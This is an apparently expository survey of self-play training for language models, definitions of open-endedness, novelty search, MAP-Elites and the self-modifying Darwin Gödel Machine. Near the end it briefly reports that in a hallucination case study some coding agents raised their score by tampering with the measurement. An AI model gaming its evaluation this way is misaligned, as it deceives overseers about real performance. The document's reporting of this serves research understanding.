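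Such a drop can happen without the solver getting worse. Huang and colleagues tested one saved version of their solver on questions from successive iterations, using GPT-4o's answers as the reference. Its accuracy fell from 59% on the first set to 47% on the third, so progress has to be measured on questions from outside the game.

Both methods improved scores on outside benchmarks. *Absolute Zero* raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score in coding and mathematics from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-curated problems. Its gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. *R-Zero* raised the mathematics average of Qwen3-4B-Base from 42.6 to 49.9 and that of Qwen3-8B-Base from 48.6 to 53.7.

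Much of this improvement did not require the proposer to learn. With an untrained proposer, the two Qwen3 models still reached 45.0 and 52.1. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained their model only as a solver, and its score rose from 39.8 to 45.4, compared with 46.8 when they trained it in both roles. But the proposer was the same network as the solver, so its tasks could still change as the solver learned.

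### When self-play collapses

R-Zero improved its models at first, but their performance later declined. A model with 0.6 billion parameters performed best after the first iteration, and the 4-billion-parameter model after the third. In the fourth, the larger model's mathematics average fell from 49.1 to 46.5, still above its starting level. The majority vote used to label the questions is a plausible cause, because the share of correct labels dropped from 79% to 63% in three iterations as the questions got harder.

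Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause of the decline. The smallest model started to decline when about 71% of its labels were correct, whereas the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 49% were. The researchers suggest that training on self-generated data may also reduce diversity or amplify a model's biases. However, their comparison does not rule out wrong labels as the main cause, because smaller models might tolerate fewer errors.

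In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separate how tasks are chosen from how answers are scored. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the output of Python programs that it had proposed itself. In some runs, a strict gate admitted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice. In others, every readable proposal entered training. They also varied whether rewards were based on the true output or the model's own answers. In the second case, the reward for each of the solver's 16 answers was the share of the group that matched it.

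They repeated the experiment with a small artificial language in which every valid expression has exactly one whole-number value.

| Rewards based on | Gate | Accuracy on Python (%) | Accuracy on the small language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | about 14 | about 53 |
| True outputs | strict | 71 | 61 |
| The model's own answers | strict | 67 | 60 |
| True outputs | none | 0.2 | 50 |
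| The model's own answers | none | 0.7 | 18 |

When answers are rewarded for agreeing with each other, 16 identical wrong answers all receive the full reward. Their advantages are zero, so no gradient moves the solver towards the correct answer. Rewards based on true outputs failed on Python because the proposer filled the training pool with programs that had no correct answer to learn. The output of these programs depended on chance details, such as the order in which Python happens to store a set.

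Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate matters more than the reward. On the small language, however, accuracy stayed near its starting level when training used true outputs without a gate. They attribute this to the language, which cannot produce ambiguous programs for a gate to filter out. Their proposer's reward may also have encouraged the collapse. It was 1 − p even when the solver never succeeded, so impossible tasks earned the highest reward, whereas *Absolute Zero* gives them none.

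When the gate let through 5% of the invalid programs, the damage barely showed in the solver's test accuracy, but the gap between its reward and its true accuracy on training tasks rose from 0.16 to 0.44. When the gate let through 40%, test accuracy was 0.4%.

### Valid tasks that teach nothing

A program can pass every validity check and still be poor practice. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in which the checker was exceptionally reliable. The solver wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language whose compiler checks every step. The proposer, which learned from how often the solver succeeded, began to write needlessly complicated theorems, and eventually over 80% of them had conclusions made of alternatives joined by "or". The proofs were still correct, but practising on these theorems did not help the solver with the problems the researchers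 cared about.

Their remedy adds a third role, a guide, which is a fixed copy of the model with a little extra training in the grading format. The proposer starts from a theorem that the solver has not yet proved and writes a simpler, related one. It earns

R = R_solve × R_guide

R_solve is 1 − p, except that it is zero if the solver never succeeds or the task is among the easiest 30% in the batch. R_guide is the guide's grade for relevance and clarity. The reward is the product of the two, so a convoluted theorem gets a low reward even if its difficulty is ideal.

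After 200 rounds of self-play on 3,323 target problems, a 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of them than a related 671-billion-parameter model solved in four attempts at each. The comparison is uneven because the smaller model had been training on those same problems and got credit for any it solved even once. A comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems is more informative. Self-play passed the estimated ceiling for ordinary reinforcement learning within 80 rounds, and its own estimated ceiling was 7% higher. Both ceilings come from fitted curves, which the researchers treat as a supplement to the measured results.

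Freezing the proposer also gave worse results in this experiment, because the solver soon ran out of useful problems. Training the proposer had made only a small difference in *Absolute Zero*. It may help mainly in long runs, after the solver has mastered the tasks that an untrained proposer tends to write.

Either the proposer or the solver can stall when its outputs lose variety. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) finds that the variety of R-Zero's questions stops growing early, at about the time the solver's progress levels off. Measures based on wording don't detect this, because a proposer can reword essentially the same problem many times. The solver's answers can also become too uniform. If it responds to a question the same way every time, its success rate is 0 or 1, and the proposer gets no reward in either case. Bailey and colleagues saw the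 proposer lose its training signal this way under one of the reinforcement learning methods they tried. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that outputs also became less random during *Absolute Zero* training, but more slowly when the proposer was frozen.

Some newer methods return to the idea behind AlphaStar's league. According to the review *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), these methods train several subpopulations that evaluate one another, so that no model is the only evaluator of its own output.

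### A trustworthy judge and a rich game

In Go, the rules determine who won, and training does not change them. Self-play on language tasks needs a judge that is equally independent of the players. Python and Lean provide one for some tasks, and *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) uses conventional optimisation software to check the problems its proposer writes. Essays and advice have no such checker, so *J-Zero* (2026) trains a judge alongside the proposer and solver, using predefined pairs of better and worse answers. Because the judge also changes during training, the method depends on whether those pairs can stop it from drifting along with the solver.

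The game also has to offer something new to learn. Two perfect tic-tac-toe players always draw, so further self-play cannot improve either of them. Self-play on Python programs can also stop producing improvement, even though Python can express any computation. In Pu and colleagues' best run, accuracy rose quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly as the solver reused stored tasks, and stopped improving after about 440. With the strict gate, fewer than 1% of proposals late in training were both valid and suitably difficult.

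When Pu and colleagues loosened the gate by letting in 5% of the invalid programs from step 150 onwards, accuracy at step 500 was 48% instead of 69%. They recommend periodically adding tasks from outside the game. Bailey and colleagues' proposer already has an outside source, because it starts each new task from an unsolved theorem on a fixed list.

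## What open-endedness means

An open-ended system would never run out of new things to produce, unlike self-play, which stops helping once it yields nothing new to learn. The idea comes largely from artificial life, a field that simulates living processes. *On the potential for open-endedness in neural networks* (Guttenberg, Virgo and Penn, 2018) describes the field's central puzzle, which is why simulated evolution tends to settle on a small set of organisms while evolution on Earth seems to keep going. Researchers have no agreed measure of open-endedness, as *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) points out, but several have proposed precise definitions.

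### Novelty and learnability

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines open-endedness in terms of an observer who tries to predict what a system will produce. The system S produces a sequence of artifacts X₁, X₂ and so on, which could be organisms, scientific papers or successive versions of a Go program. After seeing the first t artifacts, the observer O uses a statistical model X̂ₜ to predict a later artifact, X_T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong that prediction is, and E averages the loss over chance events in the system.

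The system is novel if

∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T: E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

where ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". In this condition, the observer stops learning after t artifacts. Whichever later artifact T we pick, an even later one, T′, must be harder for the observer to predict.

The system is learnable if

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T: E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Here the artifact T stays the same, and the observer must predict it better after seeing more of the history before it, t′ artifacts instead of t. A system is open-ended for the observer if and only if it is both novel and learnable.

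Suppose an observer reads the wandering lake's exact temperature at every step and predicts that it will stay the same. The temperature moves with a variance of 0.01 per step, so the expected squared error is 0.01(T − t). At step 100, the error is 0.10 for a prediction about step 110 and 0.20 for one about step 120, so the lake is novel. By step 105, the error for step 110 has fallen to 0.05, so the lake is also learnable. It satisfies both inequalities, though few people would call a lake's temperature open-ended.

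### From television static to science

| System | Observer | Condition that fails | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television static | Anyone | Novelty | From the start |
| Static on randomly changing channels | Anyone | Learnability | From the first change |
| Fixed dataset, easy items first | Reader with limited memory | Learnability | When the reader starts to forget |
| Fixed dataset, easy items first | Reader with perfect memory | Novelty | After the last item |
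| Go program in self-play | Expert player | Eventually novelty | When the program stops finding new play |
| Go program in self-play | Average player | Learnability | When its play becomes too strange to learn from |
| Go program in self-play | Perfect player | Novelty | From the start |
| Frozen language model | Observer who can model its training data | Novelty | Once the observer has done so |
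| Biological evolution | Biologist | None known | Over the history of life so far |
| Human science | Research student | None known, if learnability allows exceptions | So far |

Every frame of television static comes from the same distribution, so an observer who has stopped learning predicts frame 1,000 as badly as frame 100. Random channel changes may be surprising, but the channels already seen do not help the observer predict the next one.

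A fixed dataset in random order behaves like static, but a good order can make it seem open-ended for a while. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone reading increasingly complex Wikipedia articles. Once the reader's memory is full, new articles displace old ones. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will find an article on the chain rule harder. In a narrow subject such as elliptic curve cryptography, the reader would run out of articles before filling their memory.

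For Go, the artifacts are the versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that training produces. Hughes and colleagues argue that AlphaGo is open-ended for human experts because it kept finding winning moves that professionals thought unlikely, and people who study its play do better against it. This argument is looser than their definition, which uses prediction error rather than win rate. An open-ended program also need not explore the whole game. Other researchers later found strategies that beat similar programs and were simple enough for amateurs to learn.

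A language model with frozen parameters draws its answers to a given prompt from one fixed distribution, so the argument about static applies. People may still find the model open-ended over a broad range of topics because they cannot remember everything it has produced. The argument also fails if the model's earlier outputs change its later prompts, in which case the system to test is the whole loop rather than the model alone. In Kumar and colleagues' Core War experiments, for example, GPT-4.1 mini stayed the same while the archive and the opponents changed.

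Evolution is the standard example of an open-ended system, but it is hard to check whether it satisfies the inequalities, because the expectation is an average over identical copies of the system and there is only one history of life.

In science, a student who knows Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, while reading the earlier papers makes each later one less surprising. But one misleading paper would violate learnability, because every addition to the history has to improve every later prediction. Hughes and colleagues therefore suggest a weaker version, in which the loss is merely unlikely to stay the same or rise:

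P(ℓ(t′, T) ≥ ℓ(t, T)) < δ

for some small δ.

### Agents with an endless supply of goals

Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) propose a weaker requirement in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*. An observer considers a process open-ended if, at any time, it will later produce something that the observer considers new. The process must therefore produce infinitely many distinct things.

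Sigaud and colleagues apply this to agents that receive a goal as input and earn a reward that depends on that goal. The learning problem is open-ended if an open-ended process generates the goals. The goals may come from the environment, from people or from the agent itself. They call an agent that generates all its own goals autotelic.

An undemanding observer would accept some trivial processes as open-ended. One agent could set itself the goal of counting to 1, then 2, then 3, and so on. Another could aim for ever higher speeds that approach its top speed without reaching it. Sigaud and colleagues suggest using stricter observers or requiring new kinds of goals, such as moving from goals about speed to goals about stacking objects. They also acknowledge that their definition does not require the agent to get better at anything.

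Under Hughes and colleagues' definition, counting is not open-ended for any observer who knows the rule "add one", because that observer's predictions are always correct. But an observer who always guesses the latest number has a squared error of (T − t)², which passes both tests, so a trivial sequence can be open-ended for a poor enough predictor.

### Agents that never stop adapting

Continual reinforcement learning concerns the learner rather than what a system produces. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the setting in which the best agents never stop learning. The definition uses a basis, which is a chosen set of behaviours that an agent could settle on, such as all the behaviours that one neural network can produce with different weights. Learning means switching between members of the basis in response to experience.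 An agent "reaches" the basis if it might at some point settle on one member for good. A continual learner never reaches the basis, and a problem counts as continual reinforcement learning if all the best agents are continual learners.

Abel and colleagues' main example is a collection of small grid worlds with different walls and rewards. At every step, the world switches to another with probability 0.001, and the agent isn't told which world it is in. No fixed policy in the basis is best in every world. Using ten worlds, they compared two versions of Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each position. The version with a constant step size of 0.1 earned more reward than the version whose step size shrank to zero, just as a constant step size tracks a changing quantity better than a plain average does.

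Whether an agent counts as a continual learner depends on the basis. Suppose the rule in tic-tac-toe keeps changing without warning between completing rows and avoiding them. If the basis contains only "complete rows" and "avoid rows", a good player never stops switching between the two. If it also contains "follow whichever rule fits the last result", the same player has settled on one behaviour. Abel and colleagues reply that any definition of learning probably needs some arbitrary reference point, and that in practice the network's design and the available computing power determine the basis.

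In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) propose a larger break with tradition. They argue that continual learning conflicts with the focus on optimal policies, the usual model of environments, the expected sum of rewards as the main score, and benchmarks divided into episodes.

### The information that a reward requires

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable policies without learning anything that improves its performance. Their own definition counts only information that the agent needs for a higher reward. They develop it for bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward that depends on unknown facts θ. The bit-equivalent of a reward level ρ is

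B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) for which the expected reward is at least ρ

where A is the chosen action and I(θ; A) is the mutual information, which measures how much the choice depends on the facts. If a machine has eight levers, naming one takes at most 3 bits, so no reward it can pay has a bit-equivalent above 3 bits. An agent might measure a lever's payoff to a hundred decimal places, but this extra information would not help it choose.

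An environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose bit-equivalent, averaged over the first T steps, grows at least in proportion to T. Zhu and Van Roy prove that several standard bandits fail this test. Even with infinitely many levers whose average payoffs are drawn independently from the same distribution, the average bit-equivalent is at most ln T nats, or about 20 bits after a million steps.

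They then construct an environment that passes, the "insatiable linear bandit". It is equivalent to an endless row of switches, each with a hidden value drawn from a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 1. The agent turns on any finite number of switches and receives the sum of their values plus some noise. About 16% of the switches have positive values. Without noise, an agent could try one new switch per step and leave on only those that raised the reward. Its reward would then grow by 0.083 per step on average.

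This growing reward requires a growing amount of information. To expect a value of m from a switch instead of −1, the agent needs at least (m + 1)²/2 nats of information about that switch (a nat is about 1.44 bits). This is at least 2m, so every unit of expected reward requires at least 2 nats.

Thompson sampling, a standard method, fails here because it samples a value for every switch and requires turning on all those with positive samples, of which there are infinitely many. Limiting it to a fixed number of switches also fails, because that caps the useful information. Zhu and Van Roy give a variant that succeeds. They also show that a version with rewards of only 0 or 1 is open-ended, so rewards need not grow without limit.

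The hidden values and the reward rule never change in this environment, so learning can be open-ended under a fixed objective by this definition. But the definition requires a reward, which makes it hard to apply to biological evolution or to science as a whole.

### Change without open-endedness

An environment can keep changing without being open-ended. In Kashtan and Alon's circuit experiments, the goal switched regularly between two alternatives. An observer who noticed this pattern could predict every later goal, so the sequence of goals was not novel.

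Continual learning does not guarantee open-endedness either. In the ten grid worlds, the best agents never stop adapting, but they may return to the same ten policies forever. Sigaud and colleagues make this criticism of Abel and colleagues' definition. They add that an agent might even stop learning if it remembered all the solutions.

A curriculum is a sequence of tasks ordered to help learning, often from easy to hard, and it can end. For example, a tic-tac-toe player could face a random opponent, then one that blocks obvious threats, and finally a perfect one. Once the player learns to draw against the perfect opponent, it has nothing more to learn from the curriculum.

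Sigaud and colleagues also argue that agents with open-ended goals must keep learning. Whether that is true depends on what the observer counts as new. An undemanding observer would count each sum in an endless list of different sums as new, but a calculator can solve them all without learning anything.

### Choosing the observer

If open-endedness depends on the observer, two people can disagree about the same system without either being wrong. Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a system that designs aircraft. A mouse cannot learn from the designs, an engineering student finds them new and instructive, and an alien expert finds nothing new in them.

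Hughes and colleagues reply that the question has a definite answer once someone specifies the observer, so experiments can test it. The observer's loss must be fixed without knowledge of the system. Otherwise, an observer could ignore the artifacts, invent more interesting ones and call the system open-ended. They also suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree if their predictions approached Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs every computable explanation by its simplicity. No computer can carry it out exactly, and they leave open whether observers would agree.

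A program can also serve as a fixed observer. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses CLIP, a model that represents images as lists of numbers, to compare each frame of a simulation with all earlier frames. A frame's score is one minus its similarity to the most similar earlier frame. Because the observer is fixed, scores are comparable between runs, but they measure only novelty, not learnability.

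Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham argue that researchers should study the mechanisms that produce open-endedness instead of only trying to quantify it, a view cited in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025). Labelling a system open-ended does not explain how it became so, but researchers still need some way to recognise open-endedness to know whether a mechanism produces it.

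### Judging from a finite run

No finite run can prove that a system will never stop producing new things. The novelty condition cannot hold within a finite run, because some artifact in the run has the highest loss and no later artifact exceeds that loss.

Sigaud and colleagues suggest plotting the number of new goals an agent has found and extrapolating the curve. The agent is open-ended if the curve keeps rising, even logarithmically, rather than leveling off. But these cases can be hard to tell apart. Suppose one agent finds new goals at a rate of 100/t at step t and another at a rate of 100/t^1.1. The first agent's total grows without limit, while the second's never exceeds about 1,060. After 1,000 steps, the totals are about 750 and 560, and both are still rising.

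Similarly, Abel and colleagues prove that in continual learning, no general procedure can decide whether an agent will ever settle on a member of the basis.

Hughes and colleagues avoid the need for proof by adding a time horizon, so a system can be open-ended for a month or a century. A claim about a set period is weaker than a claim that a system is open-ended forever, but evidence can support it. They estimate a horizon of about one month of training for AdA, a DeepMind agent that learns simulated tasks, because its novelty began to level off after that.

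### Worthless novelty

Guttenberg and colleagues give two examples of endless or nearly endless variety that achieves nothing. Mutations in an infinitely long stretch of nonfunctional DNA could produce new sequences forever. A language can assign ten words to ten concepts in 3,628,800 ways, all equally useful.

Requiring learnability excludes some worthless novelty, such as the random channel changes, but not all of it. The lake still meets the definition because forecasts of its temperature are less accurate for more distant dates and improve as the date approaches. Even a lake that always drifts back towards the same average temperature can meet it for this reason, as can mutations in useless DNA.

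Hughes and colleagues let the observer's loss determine what is interesting, and the loss can exclude features that do not matter. They also suggest subtracting an estimate of the irreducible randomness from the loss. For the lake, the result depends on what counts as irreducible. Subtracting only the randomness of the final move leaves an error of 0.01(T − t − 1), so the lake still passes. Subtracting everything that nobody could have known at step t leaves zero error, so the lake fails.

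Another approach requires deeper kinds of change. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) describes a scheme by Wolfgang Banzhaf and colleagues in which ordinary movement and changes of state count only as variation. The lake's temperature, for example, varies, but the same equation always describes it. An open-ended system must keep producing novelty that changes the model needed to describe it.

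*TerraLingua* (2026), a study of communities of language-model agents, also shows why novelty is not enough. The agents created artifacts that others could build on. Two experimental conditions produced novel artifacts at higher rates than the standard one, but their artifacts had lower complexity scores (0.63 and 0.60, against 0.68). The study attributes the extra novelty to noise and recommends also checking whether artifacts persist, build on earlier ones and become more complex.

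Simple systems can still satisfy longer checklists. In 2019, Arend Hintze presented a simple system that he said met every proposed requirement for open-ended evolution. He argued that researchers should instead define complexity and diversity properly. Taylor (2020), in *The Importance of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)*, agrees that both need better definitions but rejects the conclusion that open-endedness is not worth studying in its own right.

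### Can neural networks be open-ended?

Guttenberg and colleagues argue that neural networks seem less open-ended than evolution mainly because researchers usually train them to improve a fixed score on a fixed task. They examine three obstacles that also affect simulated evolution: loss of diversity, a limit on complexity, and the failure to form new kinds of individuals.

Ordinary training pushes a network towards one best output for each input. If the correct answer is 1 half the time and −1 the other half, a network that minimises squared error will output 0, which is never correct. Training can instead give the network a random number as an extra input, let it make several attempts and score only the closest, so that producing both answers works best. Generative adversarial networks train one network to produce realistic examples and another to detect fakes, so each network's objective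 changes as the other learns. The first network often jumps between a few kinds of output instead of covering them all.

Complexity stops growing when the pressure to add more falls below the pressure to remove it. Suppose another unit of complexity brings a benefit of 1/c at complexity c and carries a penalty of 0.1. Growth then stops at c = 10. If the benefit is instead always 0.2, growth never stops. Competition can keep the benefit from shrinking. For example, plants that shade each other gain an advantage by growing taller than their neighbors, however tall they already are.

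Guttenberg and colleagues cite experiments in which image classifiers kept improving as their training data grew from 10 million to 300 million images, if the networks were large enough. They take this as a sign that the training method does not limit how much a network can absorb. But the complexity in these experiments came from the photographs. Self-play in Go is better evidence that networks can generate complexity themselves, although the rules of a fixed game probably limit how much useful complexity they can find.

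The later findings on plasticity loss weaken this part of the argument by suggesting that plenty of data and a large network may not be enough. They do not prove that there is a barrier, because some remedies worked over long sequences of tasks.

The third obstacle is the hardest. When single cells joined to form multicellular organisms, they changed what counted as an individual and what natural selection could act on. Guttenberg and colleagues remark that an agent trained on StarCraft cannot decide to take up an unrelated activity such as knitting. They suggest letting networks choose which other networks to exchange information with, so that groups could form and begin to act as single learners. They do not claim to know what would produce a series of such transitions.

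## Selection for novelty and diversity

A designer who wants a search to keep producing new things can use novelty as the fitness measure. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed this in 2008 and called it novelty search. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they argue that rewarding progress towards a goal can prevent a search from reaching it, because the path to the goal may first lead away from it. Researchers call such problems deceptive.

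### A maze in which progress misleads

In their best-known example, an evolutionary algorithm evolves a small neural network that steers a robot through a maze. An ordinary fitness function scores each robot by how close it is to the goal when its time runs out. The hard version of the maze has a dead end right beside the goal. Robots that enter it score well, and any small change that takes them back out lowers their score, so the population gets stuck there.

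Novelty search ignores the distance to the goal. It describes each robot by its behaviour, in this case the place where it stops, and compares that place with those reached by the current population and by an archive of earlier robots. A robot's score is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour. Suppose robot A stops in the dead end, 1 metre from the goal, and its three nearest neighbours are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 metres away. Its novelty is 0.3. Robot B stops in a side corridor 9 metres from the goal, with neighbours 3, 4 and 5 metres away, so its novelty is 4. Selection for progress favours A and selection for novelty favours B. After many robots have stopped in B's corridor, stopping there earns little, and selection favours robots that go further.

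In the 2008 experiments, novelty search reached the goal in significantly fewer trials than a search that rewarded closeness to the goal. In harder mazes, rewarding closeness almost always failed, while novelty search succeeded in nearly every attempt. Lehman and Stanley later found that novelty search also did better at evolving a walk for a two-legged robot.

These results depend on the fitness function that novelty search is compared with. Straight-line distance to the goal is a poor measure of progress in a maze. A fitness function based on the remaining distance along the corridors would not mislead the search, but the designer would already have to know the way through to write it. Novelty search also benefits from the designer's choice to describe robots by where they stop, because in a closed maze, a search that keeps reaching new stopping places will probably reach the goal as well.

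A related experiment used Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked. *NOVELEAT*, a student paper, describes how Stanley and Brian Woolley took images from the site and tried to evolve them again, using resemblance to the original as the fitness measure. The results never became as sophisticated as the originals. This supports the claim that objectives can mislead, but the comparison is uneven because visitors could stop at any image they found interesting, while the second search had to reach a particular one. The visitors themselves might not have found that image again.

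### Too many ways to be new

Mouret and Clune (2015) argue in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* that novelty search works less well in very large behaviour spaces, because there are too many ways to be new. If a maze has 100 distinguishable stopping places, a search can cover them all. If the designer instead describes each robot by its position at ten moments, there are up to 100¹⁰ descriptions, and a robot can keep producing new ones by wandering differently around the same room. A small but badly chosen space has a similar effect. For example, a search that describes robots by how often they turn will reward spinning on the spot.

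One remedy is a minimal criterion, which Lehman and Stanley added to novelty search in 2010. A candidate must meet some basic requirement before it may reproduce. Among the candidates that meet it, only novelty counts, so passing easily gives a robot no advantage over barely passing. The idea comes from biology, where an organism must survive long enough to breed but need not be the best at anything. If the maze had no outer wall, for example, the criterion could require robots to stay within the original boundary, which would keep the search from wasting effort on robots that walk off into the distance.

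The threshold is hard to set. If it is too strict, no robot in the first generation passes, leaving none to select from, and if it is too lax, almost every robot passes. Some later versions therefore start with an easy criterion and tighten it during the run.

### The best of each kind

Quality-diversity methods look for many different solutions, each good of its kind. The best known is Mouret and Clune's MAP-Elites. The designer chooses a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and a few features, such as its height and weight, and divides the range of each feature into intervals. This makes a grid. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

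1. Generate some random candidates, measure their features and performance, and put each one in its cell. If several belong in the same cell, keep the best.
2. Pick an occupied cell at random and make a changed copy of its occupant by mutation or recombination.
3. Measure the features and performance of the copy to find its cell.
4. If that cell is empty, or its occupant performs worse, store the copy there. Otherwise discard it.
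5. Return to step 2.

Suppose a grid of robots contains these speeds:

| | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 6 | empty |
| Tall | 2 | empty | 3 |

The algorithm happens to pick the tall, light robot, the slowest of the four. Its mutated copy has a speed of 5 and fills the empty cell for tall robots of medium weight. Later the algorithm picks this new robot, and its mutated copy is short, with a speed of 8. This copy replaces the short robot of medium weight, which had a speed of 6. The fastest robot in the grid is now a descendant of the slowest. An algorithm that kept only the two fastest robots at the start would have discarded that ancestor.

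Researchers call such an ancestor a stepping stone. It survives in MAP-Elites because it competes only with robots of similar height and weight, and because every occupied cell has the same chance of supplying the next parent. Lexicase selection also protects specialists, but by shuffling test cases rather than using a grid.

MAP-Elites has a fixed objective in the sense used for the Go program. If an empty cell counts as zero, the total of all the speeds in the grid went from 15 to 20 and then to 22. This total can never fall if the measurements are exact, because only a faster robot can replace one already in the grid. The speed a new robot needs to enter a cell does change. In novelty search, however, the score for a given behaviour itself changes as other candidates move closer to it or further away. Mouret and Clune point out that a population without an archive can therefore go back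 and forth between the same areas. An archive limits this cycling but does not rule it out.

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on the eight-pixel retina task that Clune and colleagues had used to study connection costs. The grid sorted networks by connection cost and modularity. With 20 runs per method and equal numbers of evaluations, MAP-Elites filled more cells and found better networks for them than an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, random sampling, or a version of novelty search in which candidates compete with their neighbours. It also found the best single network, even though the ordinary algorithm selected only for performance.

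The family trees suggest that stepping stones explain this result. Most of the networks in the grid had parents with similar features, but the complete ancestries of four randomly chosen networks took long routes through very different regions of the grid. Four ancestries are only an illustration, and Mouret and Clune describe all their data as preliminary. They also cite a separate study in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for each cell than a search devoted to that cell alone. This is more direct evidence that stepping stones help.

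The method requires many evaluations, which *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018) names as a drawback. A grid with ten intervals for each of two features has 100 cells, but with six features it has a million. To reduce the number of evaluations, the paper proposes concentrating the search in a small part of the genome space, where good solutions of different kinds probably lie because they have much in common. The designer also has to choose the features. A grid of heights and weights, for example, does nothing to preserve robots of ordinary size that walk in unusual ways.

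### Programs that rewrite their own tools

Random mutation rarely improves a computer program because most random changes to code break it. Language models can propose changes that at least look sensible, so researchers have used them in place of random mutation. In AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, a language model with frozen parameters modifies programs from an archive partly based on MAP-Elites. The Core War experiments used a similar setup.

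*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to the program that does the modifying. The system is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Because such proofs are infeasible in practice, the Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes instead and keeps an archive of the versions it produces.

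Each member of the archive is a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the program around it. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and replacing whole files. In each round, the system chooses a parent, and a separate model reads the records of a task the parent failed and suggests one general improvement. The parent then implements the suggestion in a copy of its own code. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. This is a minimal criterion, since the new agent may score worse than its parent.

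The chance of becoming a parent depends on an agent's score α, between 0 and 1, and on n, the number of its children that can still edit code. It is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

Suppose agent A scores 0.5 and has four working children, B scores 0.3 and has none, and C scores 0.2 and has one. Their weights are 0.100, 0.119 and 0.024, so their chances of being chosen are 41%, 49% and 10%. B is slightly more likely to be chosen than A because the system has already explored variants of A. The system can choose any agent that doesn't have a perfect score.

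The agents rewrite their tools and working methods, while the language model's parameters and the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive stay the same. Their changes let them view a file by line numbers and replace a single passage instead of the whole file, and later make several attempts at a task and have a model pick the best one.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20% to 50%. On a subset of Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14% to 38%. Zhang and colleagues also ran three reduced versions of the system:

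| Version | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Polyglot subset (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| First agent makes all the modifications | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Archive kept, but the best agent is always the parent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| No archive, newest working agent is always the parent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

When the first agent made all the modifications, the system still achieved more than half of the improvement on each test. Self-modification therefore helped, but an agent that never changed could also improve others a good deal. The version without an archive made almost no progress, but it also had hardly any selection for performance, because it always continued from its newest agent, even if that agent was worse than the one before. Its failure therefore does not show that diversity is essential. The version that always built on the best agent is a better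 test of diversity. It scored about 10 points lower than the full system on SWE-bench Verified and 8 points lower on Polyglot. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, so always building on the best agent would have excluded them.

The evidence is fairly good for an experiment this expensive. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the differences on that benchmark are probably not luck. For SWE-bench Verified, Zhang and colleagues describe a single run, which cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for each of the two main comparisons. The subset scores are also somewhat inflated, because the system used the same tasks to find its best agent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, that agent scored 30.7%, up from 14.2%.

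Some improvements carried over to other benchmarks and models. The agent developed on SWE-bench Verified scored 28.9% on Polyglot. When a newer model replaced the one it had evolved with, it scored 59.5% on 200 SWE-bench tasks, while the first agent scored 19.0% with the same new model. But the agent developed on Polyglot scored only a little over one point higher than the first agent with two other models.

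On the coding benchmarks, a model that could see the hidden tests for failed tasks suggested the improvements. This could have inflated the results, although Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no solutions written to fit those tests. In a separate case study on reducing hallucination (a model's tendency to make things up), some agents did raise their score by tampering with the measurement.

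The Darwin Gödel Machine is open-ended only in how it searches. It measures fitness by the score on a fixed benchmark, which cannot exceed 100%, so an agent that solved every task would leave nothing further to select for. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks evolve along with the agents, but they did not try this.

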